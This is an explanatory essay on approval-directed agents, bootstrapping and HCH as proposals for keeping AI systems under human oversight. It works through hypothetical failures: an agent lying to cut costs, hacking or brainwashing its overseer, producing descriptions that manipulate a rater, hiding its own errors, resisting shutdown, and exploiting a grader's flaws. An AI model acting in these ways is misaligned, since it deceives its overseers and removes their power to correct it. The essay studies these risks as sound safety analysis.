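# Approval-Directed Agents and What Their Overseers Had to Understand

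## What an approval-directed agent is and how the proposals developed

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes whichever action it predicts an overseer would rate most highly. The overseer can be a person, a person with help, or another AI system. The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed the design in December 2014 as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which picks actions for what it expects them to contribute to some outcome. Many researchers who worried about AI's long-term effects expected goal-directed machines to be the main kind, so they worked on giving them goals that people could accept. Christiano asked whether the machines needed goals of that sort at all. He revised the idea several times over the next four years, and by 2018 it had contributed to iterated amplification, a training method in which people break a hard task into easier pieces and AI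 systems help with the pieces.

Every version leaves the decision to an overseer's judgment, so each needs an account of what the overseer must understand about an action before approving it.

### Hugh and Arthur

In Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) the overseer is a man named Hugh and the agent is a program named Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh himself hardly ever rates anything, because the rating is hypothetical. In the simplest version, Christiano supposed that Arthur could call on a question-answering system able to put a probability on any English sentence. For every possible action *a*, Arthur poses the same question to it: if Hugh understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide how good *a* is on a scale from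 0 to 1, what would he answer? The rule and its goal-directed counterpart look like this, with E standing for the average over whatever the agent is unsure of:

- approval-directed: choose the *a* that maximizes E[*R*(*a*)], where *R*(*a*) is Hugh's considered rating of *a*
- goal-directed: choose the *a* that maximizes E[*U*(outcome of *a*)], where *U* measures how well an outcome meets the agent's goal

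Consequences matter for both approval-directed and goal-directed agents. Christiano advised Hugh to rate one action above another whenever he expects it to have better consequences. An approval-directed Arthur therefore predicts Hugh's rating of an action, which depends on the consequences Hugh expects, while a goal-directed Arthur predicts the consequences directly and doesn't consider Hugh's opinion of the action.

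Suppose Hugh needs a flight to his sister's wedding. A goal-directed agent might have the goal of getting him there by Friday night as cheaply as possible, and it ranks its possible actions by that measure. If the airline sells reduced tickets to the recently bereaved and seldom checks, inventing a death in the family ranks highest, because nothing in the goal counts against it. An approval-directed agent, Arthur, treats Hugh's request as evidence about which actions Hugh would rate highly if he spent an afternoon considering them. Arthur takes the price into account because Hugh cares about it, along with anything else that would occur to Hugh in that time, including any objection to the lie. Arthur can also ask Hugh whether he minds a night connection, and does so when it expects him to prefer the question to a guess. One drawback is that Arthur won't book a clever route that would serve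 Hugh well if Hugh would still think it a mistake after an afternoon's thought.

Because Arthur maximizes an expected rating, the way Hugh uses the scale changes what Arthur does. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use two remedies together. Hugh can make the ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. With 0 for driving onto a bridge that falls, 1 for a safe crossing and, say, 0.995 for a detour that turns out to be unnecessary, the detour has the higher expected rating. Hugh can also rate the choice by the information Arthur had, and give a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew that the bridge was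 safe. Christiano noted that this second remedy is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and what possibilities it is considering.

An "action" in these essays can be much smaller than buying a ticket or crossing a bridge. Hugh might rate a chess program's final move, or its choices about which lines of play to explore. Christiano suggested that the steps of Arthur's internal reasoning could also be approval-directed, down to a certain level. Below that level, a program copies a number from one memory slot to another just because that is its next instruction, since checking whether Hugh approves would itself take many such copies.

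### The machine-learning terms

The later proposals use several terms from machine learning. A policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs that determines what an agent does in every situation it might observe. People have policies in this sense too, and Christiano often treats something like "a human thinking for an hour" as one.

To train a policy, engineers need a training signal, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes as a way to evaluate how well the policy does its task. The most common signal is a reward, a number that arrives after an action. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and collects rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make whatever led to more reward more likely. The goal is usually to maximize the total reward over time, often with each later reward shrunk by another constant factor γ, a little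 below 1. Researchers call the resulting sum, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, the discounted return. If a task divides into separate runs, each with its own start and finish, they call these episodes.

Unlike an ordinary reward, an approval rating already reflects what the rater expects an action to lead to. In the flight example, an ordinary reward might be zero for searching, negative for paying and large on arrival, so the policy has to learn that paying is worthwhile because of the arrival two days later. Hugh's rating of the purchase includes his expectation that the ticket will get him there. The agent can therefore be myopic, meaning that it takes the best-rated action now and leaves the rater to consider later consequences. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) draws this contrast and requires only that approval rank actions against one another. Its theoretical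 results assume the user knows the environment well enough that maximizing approval at each step also maximizes expected return. This is a strong assumption, and much of the later argument concerns what to do when it is false.

Imitation learning needs no ratings. A demonstrator does the task many times, and training brings the policy's choices closer to the demonstrator's. If Hugh is the demonstrator, the policy learns to do what he would do. An approval-directed agent does what Hugh would rate highest, so its choices differ from the imitator's wherever Hugh can recognize a good move that he would not have found.

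Hugh cannot rate every action, so an approval-directed agent also needs a model that predicts his ratings. Programmers collect examples of actions Hugh has rated and train the model to predict his ratings in new cases. Christiano gave an example from his own work, a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. It used a simple rule that did not work especially well. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B", trained a model to predict his answer, and then used that model to choose A, choose B, or ask him for more labels.

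He also sketched how Arthur would work over time. Arthur keeps a statistical model of its observations and of Hugh's approval at each time step. At step *T* it takes the action with the highest predicted approval for that step, then advances to the next step and records what it observes. Hugh can rate any action at any step, whenever he likes, and Arthur updates the model. Approval at later steps doesn't affect the choice at step *T*, whereas a typical reinforcement learner would give up some reward now for more later.

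*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* uses the term differently from Christiano, defining an approval-directed agent as one whose goal is to maximize the score it receives from an overseer. Because the overseer actually gives this score, the agent could raise it by misleading the overseer. Christiano's Arthur looks for the action his overseer would rate highest after careful consideration, even if that rating never takes place.

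### From 2014 to 2018

Christiano published the Hugh and Arthur essay on 1 December 2014 and a short sequel on 21 December about bootstrapping, which means using each agent to help oversee a slightly more capable successor. Both essays are part of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI risk, supported the blog with a grant.

At first he had in mind an agent whose designers could build the rating rule into it. He doubted that anyone could get such an agent from a black-box search, in which engineers try out many candidate programs and keep the ones that behave well. Data on approval would be scarce, and a program that earned high ratings in the tests might not go on seeking them elsewhere, just as humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive fitness, don't reliably maximize their number of descendants. He later decided that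 approval-directed agents could probably come from such a search, or from gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. *Concrete approval-directed agents* restates the design and builds it on a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning. Hugh, the overseer, then has to produce actual ratings as a training signal, perhaps for a system more capable than he is, whereas a hypothetical Hugh can have as many hours as the definition allows him.

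The name "act-based agents" dates from 2015, almost certainly from late in the year. Christiano's blog index, complete by 2 February 2016, listed *Act based agents* directly before *Abstract approval-direction*, in which he wrote that the merits of the original post and the worries about it had become much clearer "over the last year". The new name covered approval-directed agents and two related kinds: imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer them to take. All three attend to the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. Christiano credited the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety.

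Christiano admitted that he could not say exactly where act-based agents end and traditional rational agents begin. Someone watching a chess program may have preferences about the move (castling looks best), its effects (keep the bishop) and the result of the game. They may also want the win to bring the research team some respect and, beyond that, want a fulfilling life. In the other direction, they may have preferences about single steps in the reasoning that produces the move. Christiano did not claim to know where along this scale a preference stops being narrow, or which of the things that change along the way is the one that matters.

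In early 2016 he turned to the overseer's information, with essays on adequate oversight and informed oversight. Informed oversight is the problem of giving the overseer everything the agent knows that bears on how good its action is. That year he also published ALBA, a full training scheme that alternates between strengthening the overseer and training a new agent. *Capability amplification*, published on 2 October 2016, isolates the strengthening step, which Christiano defined as a transformation that turns one policy into a better one, typically by applying the weaker policy many times and using far more computation. He noted that he used to call this process "bootstrapping" but had come to find the word too broad, so the two names can refer to the same thing in different essays.

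By May 2018 outsiders were describing the proposals as a single line of work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes them as agents that maximize approval for their actions, with a method for chaining such agents in a hierarchy so that the approvals of the human at the top become more accurate. In October 2018, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, presented a method that builds up a training signal for a difficult problem by combining solutions to easier ones. OpenAI, where Christiano then worked, announced the method on 22 October and described the idea as in its very early stages, with experiments only on simple toy algorithmic tasks.

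A month later the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, began reposting the early essays as part of a series on iterated amplification. The essay on bootstrapping went up on 25 November 2018, alongside one on HCH, an imagined setup in which a person answers questions by putting sub-questions to copies of that setup. Many readers know the essays from these reposts, which date the 2014 texts four years too late and present them as groundwork for a method Christiano had not yet devised when he wrote them.

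### What it can mean to understand an action

Understanding an action can mean three different things in these texts, and successive proposals asked for different ones.

Hugh may foresee that the action will turn out well. He looks at the ticket Arthur proposes and correctly expects to reach the wedding on time. He doesn't need to know why Arthur picked this route. People who trust a good travel agent are often in this position.

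Hugh may understand how the action helps. For example, Arthur proposes a flight at six in the morning with a four-hour wait in Frankfurt, and Hugh can see that this is because the later flight often runs late and the last connection of the day leaves soon after it lands. Even when Hugh understands the reason, the plan can still fail, since fog can close the airport.

Hugh may know what Arthur knew when it chose. Suppose Arthur has seen a report that the airline is about to stop flying, but proposes the ticket anyway because Hugh, who has not seen the report, would rate such a low fare highly. Every step that Hugh can see makes sense to him, but his rating is worthless. The bridge example raises the same difficulty, because Hugh cannot judge Arthur's choice by the information it had unless he knows what that information was. Yet having all of that information would not be enough for Hugh to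 foresee the outcome or follow the reasoning. If Arthur chose the flight after comparing ten thousand fares and delay records, Hugh could have all of them and still not know whether to take the flight.

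## The 2014 view: the overseer must foresee that an action is good

Christiano's first version of the design required little of Hugh except foresight. Hugh can rate an odd-looking ticket highly without knowing why Arthur prefers it, but Arthur's choices then depend on Hugh's forecasts. Arthur will pass over good actions that Hugh wrongly expects to turn out badly and take bad ones that Hugh wrongly expects to turn out well.

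### The lesser of two abilities

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* uses chess to show how an approval-directed agent can pass over good actions. A chess program should play good moves, but an approval-directed one plays moves that Hugh thinks are good. Suppose Arthur calculates that giving up a rook wins by force in fifteen moves. In the few hours he has to study the position, Hugh would see only a lost rook and give the move a low rating, so Arthur plays something safer. A program whose goal was to win would give up the rook. If Hugh is instead a grandmaster and Arthur a weak program, Hugh would recognize the winning move, but Arthur can't predict that he would. Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both of them, so the less capable of the two limits how good the decisions are.

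Christiano thought that Arthur would still save Hugh a good deal of work, mainly because the ratings are hypothetical. One Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and spend his actual time relaxing, which in many cases is the whole point of automating a job. The hypothetical Hugh can also think about each decision for far longer than would make sense if the real Hugh had to make it. For example, Hugh wouldn't spend an afternoon choosing between two trains, but Arthur can act on its best guess about what he would conclude if he did.

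Hugh can also judge smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program explores. The program might make billions of these choices each second, and each can benefit from his deep thought. Christiano expected that the resulting system could be much smarter than Hugh, even though Hugh's ability limits each individual choice. This only works if Hugh can tell which lines are worth exploring without already knowing who wins, which is plausible in chess but harder to be sure of elsewhere.

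Christiano also let the hypothetical Hugh have powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight. Hindsight is odd to include, since a Hugh who already knows how an action turned out doesn't need to foresee anything. Finally, Hugh's abilities could grow as needed through bootstrapping.

On balance, Christiano expected approval-directed agents to be about as useful as goal-directed ones in most situations, and he called himself "cautiously optimistic". But one of the three biggest concerns he listed at the end of the essay was that this might hold only if the overseer is extremely powerful.

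### What Hugh gets in exchange

Christiano claimed that a design with this limit is easier to specify, commits its makers to less, and fails more mildly.

"Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. A designer who applies this idea to outcomes needs an evaluator who can judge the entire future of the universe. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote that this future may last billions of years and contain worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To judge it well, he argued, people would probably have to learn more than humanity knows now, become very different and wiser, and settle every open question about what kind of society they want.

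Rating a single action requires much less of the overseer. Suppose Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If Hugh has at least as much evidence as Arthur and thinks about the boxes for at least as long, then Arthur does just as well by predicting Hugh's opinion as by predicting where the diamond is. Hugh can be wrong about the box, as long as Arthur couldn't have got it right himself. Christiano's 2014 essay mostly left open how Hugh would get Arthur's evidence, and this became the main question in his 2016 work.

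A modest amount of reflection is also safer for Hugh. Someone who thinks for a very long time may end up with different priorities. He might care less about the real world, or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. Christiano thought that a few hours at a desk under normal conditions were unlikely to change Hugh in these ways, and that Arthur could predict the result more easily.

The second advantage is avoiding mistakes that designers can't undo. An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, because correcting it would not serve that goal. Designers can also lock in a bad decision theory (a rule for getting from beliefs and preferences to choices), a bad prior (the probabilities an agent starts from before it sees any evidence) or a bad way of handling infinite quantities. Arthur needs to settle these matters only when a situation requires it, and then it does whatever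 Hugh would most approve of. If its working decision theory leads to a plainly repugnant action, Hugh would rate that action low and Arthur won't take it. Arthur also looks for flaws in its own design if Hugh wants it to.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to an agent that might resist correction. Yudkowsky had imagined an agent that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. Arthur would need very little insight to predict that Hugh would disapprove of this. Likewise, if Hugh firmly tells Arthur to switch off, Arthur does so even if it calculates that it could serve him better by staying on, provided Hugh would rate switching off highest.

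None of this helps unless Hugh notices the problem, so a bad prior stays in place if all its consequences look reasonable to him. Christiano also admitted that the design offers little guidance on how a reasoner should allow for its own possible errors, because it leaves that problem to the overseer. A reader of the 2018 repost saw a danger in letting the agent change its overseer, which Christiano had counted as a strength. A manipulator would find it hard to influence every one of Hugh's decisions, but would need to persuade him only once to hand over the job.

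The third advantage is that failures are mild. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and rates everything after a quick glance. In Christiano's view, Arthur would then do its work carelessly too, rather than pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh would soon notice the poor work unless he had deliberately approved of hiding it. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its user would otherwise fix it. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence goes unused. This is a serious problem, but Hugh can work on it by trial and error.

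Christiano gave a more general form of this argument in his 2015 essay on act-based agents, hosted on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing. He pictured the possible interpretations of what a person wants as a landscape, with the right one in a huge crater of interpretations that are good enough. An agent anywhere in the crater asks the user what to do and doesn't manipulate them, so it eventually reaches the right interpretation. Even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of an action that kills them.

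Yudkowsky objected, as Christiano reported it, that a system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, on some particular notion of utility. If that notion differed slightly from the human one, the best action according to it might be to kill the users. Christiano replied that a person would find this a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, so the dispute comes down to how hard it is for a machine to see that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He thought it was easy, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had experimental evidence, and he added that his points did not fully capture his position.

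Christiano did describe one serious failure. If Hugh accidentally specifies the wrong overseer, and that overseer is intelligent, it has a reason to approve only of actions that look fine to Hugh, since otherwise Hugh will find and remove the bug. He thought this unlikely, because a botched description of Hugh would probably not describe some other intelligent being. He was more worried about agents that learn approval from examples. Someone other than Hugh might get to enter the ratings, and Arthur's behavior could change as soon as Arthur expected this.

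### How Hugh should rate

If Arthur could always predict Hugh's answer exactly, Hugh could give 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. Hugh uses the numbers in between because Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh will answer. For Arthur's choice at the bridge, the table compares all-or-nothing ratings with ratings that reflect the stakes. In the second set, Hugh gives the detour 0.999.

| Ratings | Action | Bridge would hold (99%) | Bridge would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
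|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| All or nothing | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By the stakes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By the stakes | Detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With all-or-nothing ratings, Arthur picks the action most likely to be best, even if being wrong would be terrible. By rating the detour 0.999, Hugh tells Arthur how much risk is acceptable. If *p* is the chance of collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 1 − *p*, so Arthur crosses only when *p* is below one in a thousand. If Hugh had rated the detour 0.98, Arthur would have driven onto the bridge. Hugh's ratings can therefore lead to harm even when they rank every outcome correctly, if the gaps between them are wrong.

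The two remedies in *Approval directed agents*, rating by the stakes and rating by what Arthur knew, require different things of Hugh. To rate by the stakes, he has to know how bad a collapse is compared with a late arrival, which takes no insight into Arthur. To rate by what Arthur knew, he has to find out what Arthur believed. Christiano suggested that Hugh might have enough time and resources to study Arthur's thoughts, or that several instances of Hugh might pass messages to one another to keep track of the thoughts as they develop. Christiano also suggested that Arthur's thoughts might stay comprehensible because Hugh approves only of internal changes that someone can explain to him. In 2014 he treated all this as a help to the rater and put it under "other details".

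In the same place, Christiano advised Hugh to make Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants. This matters because Arthur may at other times be sure but wrong.

### Approving the reasoning as well

Arthur has to think to predict Hugh's ratings, and that thinking might itself be goal-directed. For example, Arthur might run a calculation because the result will help it predict Hugh's rating. An agent that looks approval-directed from outside would then be pursuing a goal on the inside. Christiano's solution was to make the inner decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. If Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly should add up to behavior he approves of.

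Christiano thought that an internally approval-directed Arthur might even be better for Hugh than one that maximizes his approval. Hugh will rate some bad actions highly because he doesn't understand them. Suppose he loses track of any itinerary with more than four connections and tends to approve it. An Arthur that does whatever gets the highest-rated ticket may find such itineraries and book one. An internally approval-directed Arthur would first have to take a step such as "look for itineraries that confuse Hugh", and Hugh would rate that step very low even if he couldn't recognize the bad ticket.

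*Abstract approval-direction* defines *V*(*a*) as the extent to which the operator, on reflection, would consider *a* to be a good action. It then describes two ways to organize the agent. In the first, the agent makes every internal decision so as to raise *V*(*a*) for the action it finally takes. In the second, each internal decision *i* has its own function *V*ᵢ, which ranks the options at that point. Christiano preferred separate functions wherever designers could supply them, but he saw that they might not be able to. One can regard an ordinary training algorithm as a set of rough rules connecting each *V*ᵢ to *V*. If the rules are too rough, the agent may in effect still be making its internal decisions to raise *V*(*a*).

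One reader of the 2014 essay argued that each level of approval fixes the problem for the level above and then has the same problem itself. Christiano replied that this is a problem only if a goal-directed level lies beneath the lowest approval-directed one. He said that the levels below that point should contain only simple rules and algorithms, which don't search for anything. Four years later, a reader of the repost made a similar objection, that internal approval seemed only to move Hugh's errors down one level.

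Christiano's reply is good for a program that people write by hand, because they choose what is at its lowest level, but it is much weaker for a neural network, where training determines this. In 2014, Christiano wrote that probably the most important question to follow up was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goals inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. He told a commenter that his largest concern was that approval-directed behavior built from small approved steps might be more brittle than goal-directed behavior built from small goal-directed steps.

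### Searching for Hugh's mistakes

Without internal approval, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating, which favors actions that Hugh overrates. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in a comment on the crater argument on Arbital. He accepted that actions close to good ones may also be good if an agent chooses from the things people normally do. But an agent that optimizes looks for extremes, and Carey expected it to find high-scoring actions that nobody had thought of, some of them catastrophic.

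This effect occurs without any ill will, even when Hugh is a decent judge. Suppose that a set of actions are all equally good, and that Hugh's ratings contain random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, Hugh overrates the top-rated action by about 0.04 if Arthur picks from three actions, 0.16 if he picks from a thousand, and 0.24 if he picks from a million, although Hugh's judgment is equally accurate each time. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It does little harm when the actions differ in quality by much more than Hugh's errors, but it is dangerous when Hugh misjudges an action enormously, for example because its description confuses or manipulates him as he reads it.

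A reader of the 2018 repost imagined an unlimited computer with a perfect scan of Hugh. For each possible action, the computer shows a virtual Hugh a detailed description, and he turns a dial to show how much he approves. Arthur then takes the action with the highest rating. The reader expected the search to find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes the virtual Hugh into approving. Someone in the discussion answered that such a sequence would do its damage when Hugh reads about it and need not have any bad effect when Arthur carries it out. That is somewhat reassuring, but Arthur would still be doing something that nobody chose for its merits. It is less reassuring when a real Hugh supplies the ratings. Christiano had already acknowledged in *Abstract approval-direction* that an agent trained on real ratings would produce actions so optimized that viewing them distorts a person's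 judgment, and that some researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

Arthur might also manipulate Hugh by acting on him, and here the design has a better defense. In an exchange with a commenter on the 2014 essay, Christiano imagined that Arthur could either do nothing or hack Hugh's mind. A normal Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0.9 and hacking at 0, while a hacked Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0 and hacking at 1. An agent that maximizes its next reward would hack Hugh, because it would then get a reward of 1 instead of 0.9. Arthur instead compares the two actions as rated by the same Hugh. If it thinks the Hugh who rates them will be hacked with probability *p*, doing nothing has an expected rating of 0.9(1 − *p*) and hacking has an expected rating of *p*. Arthur therefore leaves Hugh alone as long as *p* is below about 0.47.

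Above that value the belief is self-fulfilling, since Arthur hacks Hugh because it expects to. Christiano therefore put more weight on two further precautions: making each action too small to contain a whole takeover, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen, so that a hacked Hugh's rating doesn't count.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains this defense with a comparison Abram Demski drew in 2018. An agent that aims for a good evaluation from a person can get one by deceiving or brainwashing them. If the agent instead judges each plan as the person would judge it now, a plan to brainwash them generally scores badly. Byrnes finds the same pattern in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend may badly want that friend to think he is honest, and could perhaps achieve this by trickery, but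 merely considering the trick feels shameful because he imagines what the friend would say about it now.

None of this protects Hugh from a description that misleads him while he is still in his normal state. The 2018 discussion's answer was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the actions he rates, because a weak generator is unlikely to come up with an action that fools a much stronger judge. The same answer included the caveat that even with a weak generator, a long enough search will reach actions that Hugh misjudges. So the amount of searching matters, along with the difference in intelligence.

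Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a smarter overseer would not be enough. His argument covers any system in which one part searches for plans that another part will grade highly. He gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing what she would judge to be hard work. The two behave alike at first, but as the second child grows cleverer, he learns the flaws in his mother's judgment and exploits them. The first child has no reason to look for them. Turner estimated, without experimental evidence, a chance of about 95% that nobody will train a grader able to withstand a searcher of equal intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter.

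Turner made an exception for approval-directed agents, which search over single actions rather than the exponentially larger set of plans. He thought the problem should be fairly tame when there are few possible actions, but he expected serious trouble once an action could be something like three paragraphs of English, which leaves room for a lot of persuasion. That favors Christiano's suggestion that Hugh rate small steps and counts against asking him to approve whole reports or strategies, although his considered judgment would be worth most in those cases.

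Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, replied that Turner had compared the difficulties of his opponents' approach with an ideal version of his own. Nobody knows how to make sure the first child values exactly what his mother hoped for. He might instead come to value challenges, sign up for harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Shah thought both approaches were hard, and wanted an argument that weighed the risk of a deceived overseer against the risk of slightly wrong values. Turner agreed that instilling the right values would be difficult, but thought it much easier than building a grader that a clever searcher can't fool.

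A smarter Hugh would also help with the lost rook, since he would recognize more of the good moves that Arthur finds. Byrnes doubts that people can supply such an overseer for the most ambitious work. He imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up to sound like a concept no one has yet. A present-day Hugh can't tell whether the idea is promising or nonsense, and neither can a model of him inside the AI. In 2014 Christiano hoped that earlier, simpler Arthurs would have helped Hugh become smarter by the time he faced such questions.

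## Bootstrapping: building a more capable overseer step by step

The less capable of Hugh and Arthur limits how good Arthur's choices can be, so Christiano needed a way to make Hugh more capable. His December 2014 essay on bootstrapping proposed using Arthur for this. He argued that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. The process ends when the available technology can't produce anything smarter, and by then Hugh's ability is no longer the limit.

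### How Hugh rates an action with Arthur's help

Christiano first defined the rating of an action *a* as what Hugh would say if, instead of carrying out *a*, Arthur asked him "How do you rate action *a*?" Hugh can use anything at hand to answer, including Arthur.

Suppose Arthur is considering the early flight through Frankfurt. A rating then comes about like this:

1. Arthur holds off buying the ticket and asks Hugh to rate the purchase.
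2. Hugh doesn't know how often passengers miss the connection, so he asks Arthur.
3. The instance of Arthur that receives this question has an action of its own to choose, namely its answer. It gives the answer it expects Hugh to rate highest.
4. Hugh could have Arthur's help in rating that answer too. Another instance might look for errors in the delay figures, and Hugh would oversee it in the same way.
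5. Hugh thinks over what he has learned and rates the flight.

The chain of instances is endless, but nobody has to work through it. Each Arthur only predicts a rating, and every rating is fully defined before Arthur takes its first action.

At randomly chosen times, the programmers actually ask Hugh to rate a proposal, and Arthur's model of these ratings learns from his answers. At first Arthur gives little help, so Hugh's ratings are only slightly better than those he would give alone. As examples accumulate, Arthur helps more and Hugh's ratings become more accurate, which gives the model better examples to learn from. Nobody has to schedule these rounds of improvement, but the model has to keep adjusting, because Hugh may rate the same proposal differently in the sixth month than in the first.

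### HCH

Christiano later described an idealized version of this recursion, which he called HCH. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of an essay from 29 January 2016, he imagined that Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym of the kind Yudkowsky had suggested. Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems but was the best precise definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgment.

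Everyone in this arrangement is a copy of Hugh, so nobody in it is smarter than he is. The group can outperform him only because many copies share the work. One reader wondered how the recursion ever ends, since if Hugh responds to a question by passing it on, every copy does the same and nobody answers. Another reader replied that Hugh can answer the easy questions himself and split up the hard ones. If he can't prove a theorem, he might see that three lemmas would let him prove it, and ask about each one. The copy working on the first lemma might split it again, and so on until some copy sees a proof and the answers are passed back up. This works as long as every question is smaller than the one it came from.

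Estimates of what such a tree could do are guesses. A reader asked Christiano what it could solve with ten levels if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. He guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. A full tree of that size contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years of one person's time, which is plenty of effort, but nobody knew whether a person can divide a subject like general relativity into pieces that a newcomer can handle in a day.

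If the questions don't get smaller, the definition of HCH may have several solutions, which is a worse problem. The reader who had asked about the ten levels also imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A machine that always returned it would fit the definition. Christiano agreed that a class of solutions could exist, and said that designers would have to rule out the bad ones.

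Engineers can't build HCH, but they might approximate it with a learning algorithm. Christiano defined two versions that matter here:

- HCHᴾ is a prediction algorithm *P*'s prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ is what a reinforcement learner *A* produces when it tries to get the highest evaluation from a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.

Max-HCHᴬ is defined almost the same way as the 2014 bootstrapping procedure, with *A* in Arthur's place. Neither max-HCHᴬ nor HCHᴾ can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano suspected that max-HCHᴬ would match its algorithm's ability and that HCHᴾ would fall short, but he said he didn't know. He also saw that a more guarded Hugh makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

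### What each round requires

Bootstrapping works only if, at every round, the current overseer can recognize the merit of what the slightly stronger agent proposes, given time and help, even if the overseer couldn't have thought of it. Suppose Arthur proposes the rook sacrifice that wins in fifteen moves. Alone, Hugh sees a lost rook. With help from an earlier, weaker Arthur, he can try each of the opponent's replies, find that they all lose, and give the move a high rating. The round fails if Hugh and his assistant can't follow why the sacrifice is good even after working through the replies.

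Bootstrapping therefore keeps the 2014 requirement that the overseer foresee that an action is good. But the overseer is now Hugh together with his assistants, and he may have to trust some of their findings without checking them.

To illustrate how far small steps could go, suppose Hugh starts with an ability of 1 and any overseer can judge agents up to 1.2 times its own ability. Each round produces an agent at that limit, which then helps with the oversight, making the next overseer as able as that agent. The numbers are invented, and real abilities don't fit on one scale.

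| Round | Overseer's ability | Most able agent it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 5.16 | 6.19 |

Ten rounds give an agent about 6.2 times as able as Hugh, although no overseer ever judged anything more than 20% above itself.

Suppose that training in round 4 goes better than planned and produces an agent 1.5 times as able as its overseer. The agent's ability is 2.59, but the overseer can judge only up to 2.07. Some of the agent's proposals will still be simple enough to rate correctly. With the others, the overseer may reject good ideas or approve bad ones that look good, and training will reinforce whatever it approves. If the programmers then use this agent as the assistant in round 5, its errors can affect the ratings of every later agent. They could avoid this by stopping training early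 and spreading the gain over three rounds, since two rounds at 1.2 times each would give only 1.44 times, but they would first have to notice that the agent had got too far ahead.

Bootstrapping also depends on the 20% margin staying the same. If it halved after every round, to 10%, 5% and so on, the agents would never get beyond about 1.46 times Hugh's ability, however many rounds the programmers ran. If each round had a one-in-twenty chance of letting a bad agent through, the chance of getting through ten rounds without one would be about 60%.

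### Letting agents argue

Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives a more detailed design that uses two learning algorithms, A and B. A proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. The rest of the time, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't challenge it, the action goes ahead and B scores 0. If B does, the system takes no action and a human operator scores both learners. A gets +1 for a good proposal and −1 for a bad one, and B gets +1 for an appropriate challenge and −1 for an inappropriate one. A then proposes something new. B therefore gets the highest expected score by challenging whenever it predicts that the operator is more likely than not to agree.

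While scoring, the operator can call on any number of further agents that follow the same steps. Christiano considered this critical because the operator needs their help to find possible faults in A's proposal and judge how serious they are. The 99% shortcut doesn't apply to these helpers, so B can challenge everything they propose.

That caution adds work, because challenging a helper leads to another review, which may use helpers of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that B challenges one proposal in a hundred and each review involves fifty proposals from helpers. Each review then leads to half of another on average, so the whole chain comes to about two reviews. With two hundred proposals per review, each review would lead to two more on average, and the work could grow without limit. The added work is small for ordinary actions, since at the same rate of challenges only one in ten thousand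 would start a chain of reviews.

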